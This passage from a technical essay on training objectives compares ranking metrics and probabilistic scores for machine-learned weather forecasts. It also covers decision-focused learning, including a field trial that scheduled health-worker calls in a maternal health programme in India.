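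Two ranking measures can also differ greatly. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen relevant item ranks above a randomly chosen irrelevant one, and it gives every such pair the same weight. NDCG gives more weight to items near the top of the list. Each relevant item at rank r contributes 1/log₂(1 + r), and the sum is divided by the best possible total. If the only relevant item is second on a list with 1,000 irrelevant ones, AUC is 0.999, because just one irrelevant item ranks above it, but NDCG is 0.63. Pu and colleagues call such cases extreme, but their general bounds have the same imbalance. When relevant items are rare, the factor that converts AUC regret into the worst possible NDCG regret grows in proportion to the list's length n, while the factor for the opposite conversion grows only with the square of log n. A developer who cares about the first few results therefore gets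 a much stronger guarantee from a good NDCG than from a good AUC.

Pu and colleagues tested this on MovieLens-1M, a public set of film ratings, with three training losses. The first treats each film as a separate yes-or-no question, the second (BPR) compares pairs of films, and the third (ListNet) compares whole lists.

| Training loss | AUC | NDCG@10 | Recall@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate films | 0.9047 | 0.2140 | 0.1574 |
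| Pairs (BPR) | 0.9212 | 0.2349 | 0.1871 |
| Whole lists (ListNet) | 0.9207 | 0.2434 | 0.1935 |

The loss that treats films separately did worst on all three measures. BPR and ListNet differed by only 0.0005 on AUC, which could easily be chance, but ListNet scored 0.0085 higher on NDCG@10, which counts only the first ten films. Comparing the two on AUC alone would have given no reason to choose ListNet, even though it put better films at the top of the list.

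## Weather forecasting: from squared error to scores for whole distributions

Squared error has useful derivatives everywhere, so a network can train on it without the smoothing that accuracy, Dice and recall need. Weather forecasters have also long used it to judge their forecasts, so a weather model trained on it has almost no surrogate gap by that measure. But the forecast with the lowest expected squared error usually doesn't look like real weather.

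Weather services traditionally forecast by estimating the current state of the atmosphere on a grid (this estimate is called the analysis) and solving the equations of fluid motion forward from there. A machine-learned model instead learns from decades of past analyses how the atmosphere changes over a short step, usually six hours, and repeats the step to forecast further ahead. In 2023, GraphCast from Google DeepMind and several similar models matched or beat the leading physics-based model, run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), in forecasts up to ten days ahead. These early models were typically trained to minimize mean squared error, and their maps were too smooth, with weak storms and little fine detail.

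### Why squared error favours weak storms

Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, explain the smoothing with a forecast of a single quantity. Let Y be the actual weather, measured as a departure from the average and scaled to have variance 1. The forecast X has standard deviation s and correlation r with Y. Its expected squared error is

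E[(X − Y)²] = E[X²] + E[Y²] − 2E[XY] = 1 + s² − 2rs

The derivative with respect to s is 2s − 2r, so the error is lowest at s = r. A forecast that minimizes the error therefore varies as much as the real weather only if it is perfect (r = 1). If r is 0.5, a forecast with realistic amplitude (s = 1) has an error of 1.00, and one damped to half that amplitude has an error of 0.75. Predicting the average every day (s = 0) has the same error as the realistic forecast, 1.00, even though the realistic forecast has some skill.

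Features are harder to predict when they are smaller or further ahead. The best amplitude therefore shrinks most for fine detail in long forecasts, and these forecasts have the smoothest maps. Subich and colleagues also tracked a coarse version of GraphCast during training. For temperature features about 400 km across, the amplitude of the forecasts stayed close to their correlation with the real weather, as the formula predicts.

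Meteorologists call a related effect the double penalty. Suppose a storm will hit one of two neighbouring grid cells, with equal probability, and raise the wind there by 10 metres per second. A forecast that puts the full storm in one cell is either exactly right or wrong twice, once for the missing storm and once for the false one. Its total squared error is 0 or 200, for an average of 100. A forecast of no storm also scores 100. A forecast that raises the wind by 5 metres per second in both cells always scores 50, even though the storm will hit only one of them at full strength.

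### A loss that keeps the amplitude

The squared error above can also be written as

(s − 1)² + 2s(1 − r)

The first term penalises the wrong amplitude and the second penalises poor correlation. But s also appears in the second term, so a model can reduce its penalty for poor correlation by damping the forecast. Subich and colleagues replaced that s with the larger of s² and 1:

(s − 1)² + 2 max(s², 1)(1 − r)

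With r = 0.5, the damped forecast now scores 1.25 and the realistic one scores 1.00. For a global map, the training program splits the map into waves of different lengths, computes the loss separately for each length, and adds up the results. Without the split, a model could make up for missing small features by exaggerating large ones.

Subich and colleagues continued training GraphCast on this loss for 26 GPU-days, compared with about a GPU-year to train a similar model from scratch. In five-day forecasts, the original model had lost a quarter of the energy in waves about 1,250 km long, so they took that length as the limit of its effective resolution. The retrained model keeps fine detail but has slightly too much energy at the smallest scales, so they set its limit at about 160 km, where the excess begins. The two limits use different criteria, so the improvement is hard to state as a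 single ratio.

Retraining made the forecast storms more realistic. Both models placed Hurricane Ian within about 125 km of its true position five days ahead, but the original predicted a storm that was far too weak. The retrained model's tropical cyclones for summer 2022 were about as strong as those in ECMWF's analyses, which are slightly weaker than observed. Its position errors were no smaller than the original's, which makes sense because large-scale winds steer cyclones and GraphCast already predicted those winds well.

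### A score for a range of outcomes

A single map, sharp or smooth, does not show how uncertain the forecast is. Weather services therefore run ensembles, sets of forecasts with small differences in their starting conditions or in the model. If 10 of the 50 forecasts in an ensemble predict frost, the forecast probability of frost is 20 per cent.

The usual score for such forecasts is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. Let F(z) be the forecast probability that the outcome is at most z, and let y be the actual outcome. Then

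CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(z) − 1[z ≥ y])² dz

where 1[z ≥ y] is 1 if z is at least y and 0 otherwise. For every possible threshold z, the score squares the difference between the forecast probability and what happened, and then it adds up the results. For an ensemble with members x₁ to x_M, this equals

(1/M) Σ|xⱼ − y| − (1/(2M²)) ΣΣ|xⱼ − xₖ|

The first term is the average distance between the members and the outcome. The second lowers the score as the members get farther apart. Lower scores are better, and for a single forecast the CRPS is the absolute error.

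Suppose tomorrow's temperature will be 10 or 20 degrees, each with probability one half, depending on whether a cold front arrives. The table compares three very large ensembles.

| Each member's forecast | Average distance to outcome | Half the average distance between members | Expected CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 15 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 10 or 20, equally likely | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 5 or 25, equally likely | 10 | 5 | 5 |

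The ensemble that matches the true probabilities scores best. Squared error would favour a forecast of 15, which is never right. Statisticians call a score proper if forecasters can't expect to do better by reporting probabilities other than the ones they believe, and strictly proper if they should expect to do worse by doing so. The CRPS is strictly proper for a single quantity, such as the temperature in one place.

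Training on a large ensemble would take too much computation, so developers often use only two members, and the ordinary formula is badly biased at that size. If the weather follows a normal distribution, the expected score of a two-member ensemble is lowest when its spread is only 38 per cent of the correct value. The fair CRPS replaces M² in the second term with M(M − 1), so that the expected score is lowest at the correct spread.

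For two members, the fair score is zero if the outcome falls between them and otherwise the distance from the outcome to the nearer member. A network can't guarantee a score of zero by always putting one member far too low and the other far too high, because it produces each member from separate random noise. If the spread were very wide, both members would often land far from the outcome on the same side, and the score would be large.

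This noise comes from outside the network and the CRPS is differentiable almost everywhere, so the training program can use the pathwise gradient of the CRPS itself.

### AIFS-CRPS, FGN and NeuralGCM

ECMWF trained its ensemble model directly on this kind of score. In *AIFS-CRPS*, Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024) describe a network with 229 million parameters that receives fresh noise at every six-hour step. They found that if every member but one equals the outcome, the last member can take any value without changing the fair CRPS. Because of this flaw, they mixed in 5 per cent of the ordinary CRPS.

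The network first learned to forecast one step, then two, and gradually up to twelve. By the end, the training program was differentiating through a whole 72-hour forecast, so it could use an error on the third day to adjust the parameters through every step that led to it. This needed a lot of memory, so the developers used checkpointing and split each model across several GPUs. They trained the full-resolution version with two members for about seven days on 128 GPUs.

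Lang and colleagues compared AIFS-CRPS with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble from February to September 2024, using 50 members for each. AIFS-CRPS scored 5 to 20 per cent better for most variables above the surface. The full-resolution version was also better for most surface variables, although its rain forecasts were worse after about the eighth day. Outside the tropics, its members differed too much from one another for some variables, which Lang and colleagues attribute partly to starting conditions that ECMWF had perturbed to suit the physics-based model.

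AIFS-CRPS did worse than the physics-based ensemble in the stratosphere. The training objective weighted errors above the surface in proportion to air pressure, so an error at 50 hPa, about 20 km up, counted one-twentieth as much as the same error near sea level. Lang and colleagues believe these weights caused the weakness. Even with a proper score as the objective, someone still has to decide how much each variable and height counts, and a poor choice opens a new surrogate gap.

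Google DeepMind's FGN also trains on the fair CRPS with two ensemble members. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) combines four separately trained networks, each with about 180 million parameters, so that the ensemble also reflects uncertainty about the model itself. In the last stages of training, gradients ran back through up to eight six-hour steps, or two days of forecast.

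They tested FGN on the weather of 2023 against GenCast, an earlier DeepMind model that had outperformed ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. FGN had a better CRPS in 99.9 per cent of combinations of variable, height and forecast length, by 6.5 per cent on average. That average isn't comparable with the 5 to 20 per cent for AIFS-CRPS, whose baseline was the physics-based ensemble. A smaller FGN trained only on single steps still beat GenCast in almost all combinations, so differentiating through a longer forecast helped but wasn't needed to beat GenCast.

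NeuralGCM takes automatic differentiation furthest into the physics. *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate* (2023) describes how it combines a solver for the atmosphere's equations with a neural network. The solver computes large-scale air movement and heat under gravity and the Earth's rotation. The network adds the effects of physical processes the solver doesn't represent, working on one vertical column of air at a time. Their combined result at each time step becomes the input to the next. The developers wrote the solver in JAX, so the training program can trace a forecast error back through the equations of motion to the network's parameters.

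Lang and colleagues credit this hybrid with good ensemble scores, and *Constructing Extreme Heatwave Storylines with Differentiable Climate Models* (2025) describes its temperature forecasts as competitive up to ten days ahead. To construct extreme heatwaves, the 2025 study keeps the model's parameters fixed and uses the solver's derivatives to adjust the atmosphere's starting state by gradient descent. Even this requires checkpointing to fit in memory, and gradients through longer simulations can explode, as they do in robotics.

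All three systems forecast in short steps. In *Proper Scoring Rule-based Diffusion for Probabilistic Weather Forecasting*, Park, Nam and colleagues (2026) tried training on the CRPS to forecast several days ahead in one step. For forecasts 12 hours and one day ahead, the score on held-out data generally kept improving during training. For forecasts three and five days ahead, it improved at first and then got worse, while the training score kept improving. A proper score favours the true distribution on average over many outcomes, but the training data contain only one outcome for each starting state, and a large network can memorise it.

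Park and colleagues reduced this overfitting by also giving the network a version of the future state with a random amount of noise added to it in each training example. At forecast time, the network gets only noise in place of the future state. With FGN's architecture, the method improved the CRPS by 9 per cent at three days and 7 per cent at five, but by less than 1 per cent at 12 hours.

### Realistic maps and better scores

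The CRPS is strictly proper for each place separately, but it does not measure whether a forecast captures how the weather at different places is related. Suppose two neighbouring towns each have a 50 per cent chance of heavy rain, which always falls on both or neither. One ensemble reproduces this pattern, and another gives each town a 50 per cent chance independently. Both have the same expected CRPS, but the first gives a 50 per cent chance of heavy rain in both towns, and the second only 25 per cent. That difference matters a lot to anyone managing the river downstream.

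FGN reduces this problem by using a single list of 32 random numbers to produce all the variation in its 87 million outputs, so the network can't easily vary each place independently. Alet and colleagues tested this by computing the CRPS of averages and maximums over areas from 120 to 3,828 km across. FGN beat GenCast by 8.7 per cent on the averages and 7.5 per cent on the maximums, even though GenCast trains on whole maps. They say the design doesn't guarantee realistic maps, and some of FGN's humidity maps show faint honeycomb patterns that follow the network's internal mesh.

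Developers can also change the loss. Lang, Leutbecher and Maciel (2025), in *A multi-scale loss formulation for learning a probabilistic model*, began with sine waves of random phase. The ordinary pointwise CRPS was the same for every forecast wavelength, because wavelength did not affect the distribution of values at any single point. When they split each wave into smooth and fine components and scored these separately, the score was lowest at the correct wavelength.

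They tested a two-part version on AIFS-CRPS at full resolution, with one forecast for every day of 2019. The original model had too much small-scale variation, which made the contour lines on its maps wiggly. The new loss removed much of the excess but barely changed the CRPS. NeuralGCM's developers had earlier added a CRPS for each wave in the map, down to a certain wavelength, and found that it improved the relationships between distant places.

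Lang, Leutbecher and Hatfield (2026), in *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models*, compared more alternatives, including the energy score, which replaces the absolute difference at each point with a distance between whole maps. This score is in theory strictly proper for the whole map, but it did no better than the pointwise CRPS at producing realistic small-scale variation, and its forecasts were somewhat worse in the tropics. An energy score computed over small neighbourhoods did somewhat better in the tropics, and all three losses had about the same skill elsewhere.

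They also trained smaller models on twelve different losses. Every loss that scored large and small features separately produced more realistic maps than the pointwise CRPS. Choosing among these losses made little difference, and the weights given to each scale and variable mattered at least as much. Lang and colleagues had estimated those weights only roughly from the data. All these models used a coarse grid of about one degree, so the results may differ at higher resolution. ECMWF's operational AIFS ensemble now uses the multi-scale loss.

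The retrained GraphCast shows how easy it is to overestimate a new loss's effect on skill. Subich and colleagues built an ensemble from forecasts started at different times and computed its CRPS. For the large-scale pressure pattern 7.5 days ahead, training on the modified loss lowered the score from 162.5 to 153.3. But the same amount of extra training on ordinary squared error lowered it to 155.7, which is about three-quarters of the improvement. The modified loss also made short-range rain forecasts worse. Splitting a field into waves works less well for rain than for wind or temperature, because rain is patchy and never negative.

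A model can achieve a good CRPS without being trained on it. In *Demystifying Data-Driven Probabilistic Medium-Range Weather Forecasting*, Kossaifi, Kovachki and colleagues (2026) got state-of-the-art results from one architecture with three training methods, only one of which used the CRPS. Another, based on squared error, achieved a better CRPS than GenCast for most variables. It avoids the smoothing because it moves from the current state of the atmosphere to the next in small steps, with random noise added along the way, so repeated runs produce different maps. The main advantage of CRPS training is speed. FGN makes each forecast step in a single pass through the network and produces a 15-day forecast eight times faster than GenCast, which needs many passes per step.

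### From scores to warnings

Average CRPS is a poor measure of how well a model forecasts rare events. If the wind reaches a certain speed in one of every 10,000 forecasts, a model that always gives this a probability of zero has an average squared error of only 0.0001 at that threshold. A model could become much better at warning of such winds with little change in its average CRPS.

Alet and colleagues therefore also calculated relative economic value, which measures how useful a forecast is to someone who can pay to avoid a loss. If protecting a building site costs £10,000 and prevents £100,000 of storm damage, the owner should act whenever the probability of a storm is above 10 per cent. The value is 0 for someone who knows only how often such events usually happen, and 1 for perfect forecasts. FGN had a higher value than GenCast for winds above the 99.99th percentile. The two had about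 the same value for equally extreme temperatures, although FGN had the better CRPS for nearly every variable.

The results for tropical cyclones were stronger. At lead times of 3 to 5.5 days, FGN predicted a cyclone's position about as accurately as GenCast did with one day less lead time. Some of this advantage came from FGN's shorter time steps, which help the software that finds cyclones in the maps, but a version of FGN with GenCast's 12-hour steps was still more accurate than GenCast beyond two days. FGN's probabilities of a cyclone passing through a given place also had higher economic value than GenCast's for almost all ratios of cost to loss.

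A global model can still be the worse choice for a local forecast. *Value of Adding AI Weather Model Ensembles to a Multi-model Probabilistic Blend* (Sop Nkuiate, Evans and colleagues, 2026) compared AIFS-CRPS with the UK Met Office's physics-based ensemble for temperatures at British weather stations. From November 2024 to January 2025, the Met Office's ensemble had the better CRPS at every forecast length except five days, and it gave better probabilities of unusually low temperatures at every length. The Met Office model has a grid spacing of about 2 km, compared with roughly 30 km for AIFS-CRPS, so it can represent hills and coasts much better.

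A weighted average of the two ensembles, with 80 per cent of the weight on the better one, beat both at every forecast length. Correcting AIFS-CRPS for each station helped about as much as it helps physics-based forecasts. The correction is also fitted by minimising the CRPS, but it has only four parameters, so a simple search without derivatives is enough. *Post-processing improves accuracy of Artificial Intelligence weather forecasts* (Trotta, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) reports similar success in Australia with ECMWF's earlier, squared-error model. Corrections developed for physics-based forecasts also improved that model's forecasts, and adding them to a blend of two physics-based forecasts made the blend more accurate. As with thresholds in medical images, adjusting a model's output after training can provide some of the benefit of a better objective.

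All of this evidence comes from comparing forecasts with later weather. It doesn't show whether people evacuated sooner or lost less money. Relative economic value comes closest, but it assumes a user who knows C and L and always acts on the probability. Subich and colleagues warn forecasters against "confusing what's easy to calculate with what's truly important". A developer who knows the costs of one decision can train on those costs directly, but a public forecast has to give a farmer, an airline and a flood agency the same probabilities.

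## Scheduling and health outreach: training a predictor on the cost of its decisions

A delivery company usually predicts travel costs only to choose routes. It passes the predictions to an optimiser, a program that searches for the cheapest choice within the constraints, and the drivers take the routes it returns. The measure of success is the actual cost of those routes. Most developers would train the predictor on squared error and use the optimiser only afterwards, which researchers call two-stage learning or predict-then-optimise. In decision-focused learning, the training program also runs the optimiser, and the training objective is the cost of the decisions that result from the predictions.

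Suppose two routes cost 10 and 11, and a planner chooses the one with the lower predicted cost. A model that predicts 5 and 6 has a squared error of 25 + 25 = 50, but the planner still chooses the right route. If another model predicts 10.6 and 10.5, the squared error is only 0.36 + 0.25 = 0.61, but the planner chooses the wrong route.

Regret is the extra cost of acting on the predictions instead of the truth. Let y be the list of true costs and ŷ the list of predicted ones. A decision w is a list with a 1 for each route taken and a 0 for each route left out, and w\*(y) is the cheapest decision when the costs are y. Then

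Regret = y·w\*(ŷ) − y·w\*(y)

where the dot means multiplying each cost by its entry in w and adding up the results. The first model's regret is 0 and the second's is 11 − 10 = 1. The optimiser compares the two predictions with each other, so an error that affects both routes equally does no harm.

### Differentiating through an optimiser

To train on regret, the program needs to know how the decision changes when the predictions change. An optimiser may take thousands of steps, and storing them all for reverse mode would use a lot of memory. Implicit differentiation needs only the final solution. Every solution satisfies a set of equations, the optimality conditions, which for a smooth problem without constraints just require the slope of the cost to be zero. If we write these conditions as g(w, ŷ) = 0, a small change in ŷ must change w in such a way that they still hold:

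∂g/∂w × dw/dŷ + ∂g/∂ŷ = 0

The program solves this linear system for dw/dŷ, and reverse mode then continues from the optimiser into the predictor as usual.

Donti, Amos and Kolter used this method in 2017 to schedule electricity generation, in an early study of decision-focused learning. A grid operator has to decide how much to generate before knowing the demand, and a shortage costs much more than a surplus. For example, suppose a missing unit costs £10, a surplus unit costs £1, and the forecast is a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s. The optimality condition is that the probability of a shortage equals 1/11, so the cheapest plan is to generate m + 1.34s. The derivatives of this plan are 1 for m and 1.34 for s, so the training program can calculate how changing either number would affect the cost of a shortage. Donti and colleagues trained a network this way on past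 demand, and its schedules cost less than those of a network trained for accuracy.

The same method fails on a linear program, a problem in which the costs and constraints are weighted sums of the decisions. Many routing and scheduling problems take this form, often with the decisions also required to be whole numbers. The solution to a linear program is at a corner of the region that the constraints allow. A small change in the predictions normally leaves the solution at the same corner, so the gradient of regret is zero, as it is for accuracy.

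### Smoothing the program or replacing the loss

One repair is to add a small penalty on the squares of the decisions during training. Imagine that the company can send a share w of its vans along the first route and the rest along the second. The optimiser now minimises

ŷ₁w + ŷ₂(1 − w) + (μ/2)(w² + (1 − w)²)

where μ sets the strength of the smoothing. Setting the slope to zero gives w = 1/2 + (ŷ₂ − ŷ₁)/(2μ), as long as this lies between 0 and 1. With predictions of 10.6 and 10.5 and μ = 0.5, the share on the first route is 0.4 and the regret is 0.6. The derivative of the regret is 1 for the first prediction and −1 for the second, so gradient descent lowers the first and raises the second, as it should.

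But if the model predicts 12 and 10, the difference is larger than μ, and the optimiser sends every van along the second route. The regret is 1 and its gradient is zero again. Raising μ to 10 would restore the gradient, but the optimiser would then send only 55 per cent of the vans along the better route, even when given the true costs.

In *Minimizing Surrogate Losses for Decision-Focused Learning using Differentiable Optimization* (2025), Mandi, Mahmutoğulları and colleagues found the same dilemma in larger problems. They had an optimiser pick the most valuable of up to 100 items whose predicted values were different whole numbers. The gradient of regret was always zero when μ was below 1. Raising μ above 1 produced nonzero gradients, but the optimiser then no longer picked a single item.

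Elmachtoub and Grigas proposed a different repair, a surrogate loss called SPO+ (for "smart predict, then optimise"):

SPO+ = (2ŷ − y)·w\*(y) − (2ŷ − y)·w\*(2ŷ − y)

The quantity 2ŷ − y is the true cost with the prediction error doubled. SPO+ measures how much worse the truly best decision looks under these distorted costs than the decision that they favour. Predictions of 10.6 and 10.5 give distorted costs of 11.2 and 10.0, so the loss is 1.2. SPO+ is never lower than the regret, which is 1 here, and it is convex in the predictions, so it has no false minima for gradient descent to get stuck in. Since it has kinks, training uses a subgradient, which stands in for the gradient at a kink:

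2(w\*(y) − w\*(2ŷ − y))

In the example, the subgradient is 2 for the first route and −2 for the second. With a learning rate of 0.1, the predictions move to 10.4 and 10.7, and then to 10.2 and 10.9, where the loss is zero. The model already picks the right route after the first step, but training continues until the predicted difference is at least half the true one. This margin protects the decision against small errors on new data. If the model predicts 12 and 10, the subgradient is still 2 and −2, so the predictions keep moving where training on the smoothed regret would have stalled. SPO+ also works with any optimiser that can return a solution, because the training program never differentiates the optimiser.

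### Regret and training time in experiments

In *Decision-Focused Learning*, Mandi, Kotary and colleagues (2023) tested eleven decision-focused methods on seven problems and published the code as a benchmark. The 2025 experiments then tested whether a smoothed, differentiable optimiser is better used to minimise regret directly or to minimise a surrogate.

Mandi and colleagues used three problems: finding the lowest-cost path across a grid, choosing the most valuable items within two capacity limits (a "knapsack" problem), and deciding which facilities to open and which customers each should serve. Besides SPO+, they tested a contrastive loss that adds the true regret to the amount by which the truly best decision looks worse than the chosen one under the predicted costs. This second term still provides a useful gradient when small changes in the predictions don't change the decision.

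The table gives the average regret on new data, as a share of the best possible result, with training time in brackets. The grid measured 10 by 10, the knapsack problem had 200 items, and the facilities served 100 customers.

| Training objective | Optimiser during training | Cheapest path | Knapsack | Facilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | None | 0.46 (0.3 s) | 0.24 (0.3 s) | 0.12 (0.3 s) |
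| Regret | Smoothed, exact derivatives | 0.45 (3.3 s) | 0.32 (6.4 s) | 0.20 (20.5 s) |
| SPO+ | Linear, no derivatives | 0.37 (2.1 s) | 0.20 (2.3 s) | 0.12 (11.5 s) |
| Contrastive | Smoothed, exact derivatives | 0.35 (3.2 s) | 0.19 (6.4 s) | 0.09 (20.8 s) |
| Contrastive | Smoothed, approximate derivatives | 0.37 (1.4 s) | 0.19 (2.1 s) | 0.09 (2.9 s) |

Training directly on regret, the objective closest to the success measure, gave the worst decisions on two of the three problems, worse even than squared error, which does not depend on the decision. The contrastive loss did best or tied for best on all three problems. SPO+ beat squared error on the first two and matched it on the third.

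Exact derivatives of the optimiser were also unnecessary. The approximate version, DYS-Net, replaces the optimiser with a fixed series of matrix multiplications, and in the backward pass it replaces a matrix that is slow to invert with the identity matrix. With the contrastive loss, it gave nearly the same regret as the exact version and took one-seventh of the time on the facilities problem. On a larger version with 250 customers, it reached a regret of 0.10 in 4.2 seconds, compared with 0.15 in 27.7 seconds for SPO+.

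Decision-focused training is still slower than training on squared error, because the optimiser has to solve a problem for every training example on every pass through the data. *A Dual Perspective on Decision-Focused Learning* (2025) describes running time as a central obstacle to using it on problems of realistic size, especially when developers have to repeat the training to tune it. Shah, Wang and Wilder took the optimiser out of the training loop in *Decision-Focused Learning without Differentiable Optimization* (2022). They learned a loss that approximates the quality of the decisions, much as other researchers have learned approximations of edit distance. Their method calls the optimiser only to collect examples for learning this loss, and they can make the loss convex, unlike many hand-made surrogates.

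### Choosing whom to call in a maternal health programme

All of these results come from simulated problems. The first large field trial of decision-focused learning took place in India with ARMMAN, a non-governmental organisation. ARMMAN sends pregnant women and new mothers automated voice messages with health advice, usually one to two minutes long. About 90 per cent of the women live below the World Bank's international poverty line, and 22 per cent drop out within three months. Health workers can phone women to encourage them to keep listening, but they have time to call only a small share each week.

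ARMMAN's system treats the choice of whom to call as a restless bandit, a standard model for dividing a limited resource among many people whose situation changes whether or not anyone intervenes. A woman counts as engaged in a given week if she listens to at least one message for more than 30 seconds. A network uses facts such as her age, education and income to predict the probability that she will be engaged next week. It predicts four such probabilities, one for each combination of whether she is engaged now and whether she gets a call.

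The optimiser turns these probabilities into a priority score for each woman, called the Whittle index. The index is how large a reward for not calling her would have to be to make calling and not calling equally attractive. If only the next week mattered, a call that raised her chance of being engaged from 0.3 to 0.5 would have an index of 0.2, and one that raised it from 0.80 to 0.85 would have an index of 0.05. The real index also takes later weeks into account. Each week, the health workers call the women with the highest scores.

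Two-stage training fits the four probabilities to past records by maximising the likelihood of those records. The records covered 19,944 women over five weeks, but only 3 per cent of the week-to-week changes followed a live call. A network can therefore get a high likelihood mostly by predicting what women do without a live call, whereas a good ranking depends on how much difference a call makes.

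*Scalable Decision-Focused Learning in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Wang, Verma and colleagues, 2023) showed how to differentiate through the ranking. The training program computes the indices from the predicted probabilities and turns them into a smooth rule for choosing whom to call. It then uses the old records to estimate how much engagement this rule would have produced, and differentiates the estimate with respect to the network's parameters. This objective is much closer to the success measure than the likelihood is, but it is still a surrogate, because health workers chose the recorded calls by other rules.

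### Results of the trial

In *Restless Multi-Armed Bandits for Maternal and Child Health*, Verma, Mate and colleagues (2023) randomly selected 9,000 women who had registered between April and June 2022 and had listened to at least one message in the previous 30 days. They divided the women into three groups of 3,000. One group received no live calls. In each of the other two, health workers called 300 women a week for six weeks, chosen by the two-stage network in one group and by the decision-focused network in the other. All three groups kept receiving the automated messages, and the researchers followed them for four weeks after the calls ended.

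Verma and colleagues measured engagement with the messages, not health. For each week, they counted how far the number of engaged women had fallen since the start, then added up these drops. The total for the group without calls was 1,765.

| | Two-stage | Decision-focused |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement drops prevented, compared with no calls | 181 | 560 |
| Reduction | 10% | 31% |
| p-value, compared with no calls | 0.48 | 0.024 |

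The 560 prevented drops amount to about one extra week of engagement for every five women in the group. A week counts if a woman listens to at least 30 seconds of one message, so this is a modest gain for 1,800 phone calls, but the two-stage network prevented only a third as many drops with the same number of calls.

The trial gives weaker evidence that decision-focused training beats two-stage training than the p-values suggest, because each p-value is for a comparison between one method's group and the women who received no calls. A rough calculation from the reported effects and p-values gives a p-value of about 0.13 for a direct comparison of the two methods, so chance could plausibly explain the difference. The paper also refers to an erratum on its significance tests, which is another reason not to rely on the exact values.

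Verma and colleagues did compare the two networks directly on a secondary outcome. Women in the decision-focused group listened to 17 more seconds of each message in the two weeks after a live call than in the two weeks before. The increase in the two-stage group was 7 seconds, and the difference between the groups was statistically significant. However, the two networks had chosen different kinds of women to call, and some of those women might have started listening more even without a call.

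The predictions followed the pattern of the two-route example. Verma and colleagues estimated each woman's true probabilities from her behaviour during the trial. The decision-focused network's average error was 0.31, worse than the two-stage network's 0.25, but its error was slightly lower among the women who should have had priority, at 0.35 against 0.37. Of the women it placed at the top of its list, 41 per cent belonged there, compared with 22 per cent for the two-stage network.

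An earlier trial makes the size of the advantage harder to judge. *Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026), a review of the five-year project, reports that in a seven-week trial with 23,003 women, a two-stage network reduced engagement drops by 32 per cent compared with no calls. Calling women in turn reduced them by 5 per cent, which was not statistically significant. The two-stage method did as well in that trial as the decision-focused method did later. According to *Decision-Focused Evaluation* (2023), the researchers trained the networks for successive studies on different data, and the numbers of women and calls also changed. The two-stage network may have had worse training data in the 2022 trial, or chance may have improved its result in the earlier one. Another randomised comparison of the two methods would help to show how large the advantage is.

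ARMMAN began using the system in April 2022, at first with two-stage training and later with decision-focused training, and it has served more than 350,000 mothers.

### From listening to health

ARMMAN's goal is healthier mothers and babies, and engagement is only a proxy for it. ARMMAN had some reason to expect more listening to help, since earlier studies had linked the messages to better knowledge of infant care and higher birth weight. But *Preliminary Study of the Impact of AI-Based Interventions* (2024) notes that nobody had yet shown a link between the calls the system scheduled and what the women did.

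Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Listenership*, looked for an effect on health and knowledge in a trial with 34,453 women in three cohorts. They randomly assigned half of the women to a group from which the decision-focused network selected whom to call, and the other half to a group that received no live calls. They also ran the network on the second group to find the women it would have selected. Months later, interviewers who did not know which group each woman was in phoned women from both selections and asked about their health and knowledge.

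In the first two cohorts, 30.6 per cent of women who had received a call were still taking calcium after the birth, compared with 24.4 per cent of those who had not (p = 0.04). For iron, the figures were 28.3 and 23.4 per cent (p = 0.10, above the usual threshold of 0.05). Scores on a question about the baby's birth weight rose from 0.77 to 0.84 (p = 0.008). Dasgupta and colleagues interpret this as better knowledge, but the higher scores could equally come from heavier babies, because about 99 per cent of both groups said they knew the weight and the survey counted only answers of 2.5 or more as correct.

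Most of the other questions showed no significant difference. The third cohort showed none either, and Dasgupta and colleagues attribute this to its higher engagement from the start. With more than 20 questions, chance alone would produce about one p-value below 0.05.

The choice of whom to interview may also have made the calls look more effective than they were. The 2024 study surveyed every woman selected for a call and found no conclusive effect. The 2025 study left out about a quarter of the selected women, those who had not answered the health worker's call. It could not leave out the corresponding women in the other group, because nobody had called them. Women who answer the phone may well take better care of their health in other ways. Dasgupta and colleagues compared women with similar Whittle indices to reduce such differences, but the index does not record who would have answered.

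The trial tested whether live calls improve health behaviour. It had no two-stage group, so it cannot show whether decision-focused training improves behaviour more than ordinary training does.

### When accurate predictions are enough

Theory gives a strong reason to keep the two stages apart. If costs are linear, the decision with the lowest expected cost depends only on the expected value of each cost, so a model that predicts those values correctly leads to the best decision. Elmachtoub, Lam, Zhang and Zhao compared the two approaches mathematically and concluded that two-stage training is at least as good when there is enough data and the model is correctly specified, meaning that some setting of its parameters matches the true relationship. In that case, two-stage training has an advantage because it learns from the full size of every cost, whereas regret depends only on which decision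 has the lowest predicted cost.

The advantage can reverse when no setting of the parameters fits. Suppose the difference in cost between two routes depends on the traffic, and the predictor can only model this difference as a straight line. A negative difference means the second route is cheaper.

| Traffic level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True difference | −1 | −1 | 1 | 9 |
| Line with the lowest squared error | −2.8 | 0.4 | 3.6 | 6.8 |
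| Line trained on decisions | −3 | −1 | 1 | 3 |

The line with the lowest total squared error, 16.8, tilts towards the large value at level 4 and gives the wrong route at level 2. The other line has a total squared error of 40 but gives the right route at every level. A model flexible enough to match all four values would give the right routes after either kind of training.

The 2025 benchmark favours decision-focused training because Mandi and colleagues generated the costs from a sixth-degree polynomial but gave every method a linear predictor, a common set-up in this field. A company with a flexible network and plenty of data should expect a smaller gain. This is consistent with simulations by Verma and colleagues, in which the decision-focused network's lead over the two-stage network was largest with two records per simulated woman and shrank as they added more. *Decision-Focused Learning*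 (2026), a tutorial on when ordinary prediction fails, still lists a systematic account of this gap among the most promising subjects for research.

Decision-focused training also ties the predictor to one decision problem. If the delivery company gains a rail link that costs 8, the predictions of 5 and 6 would make the optimiser keep using a road that actually costs 10. Predictions of 10.6 and 10.5, which led it to choose the wrong road before, would now lead it to choose the railway, correctly. A two-stage predictor can be used for the new problem without retraining, much as a segmentation network with accurate probabilities can be used with a new threshold.

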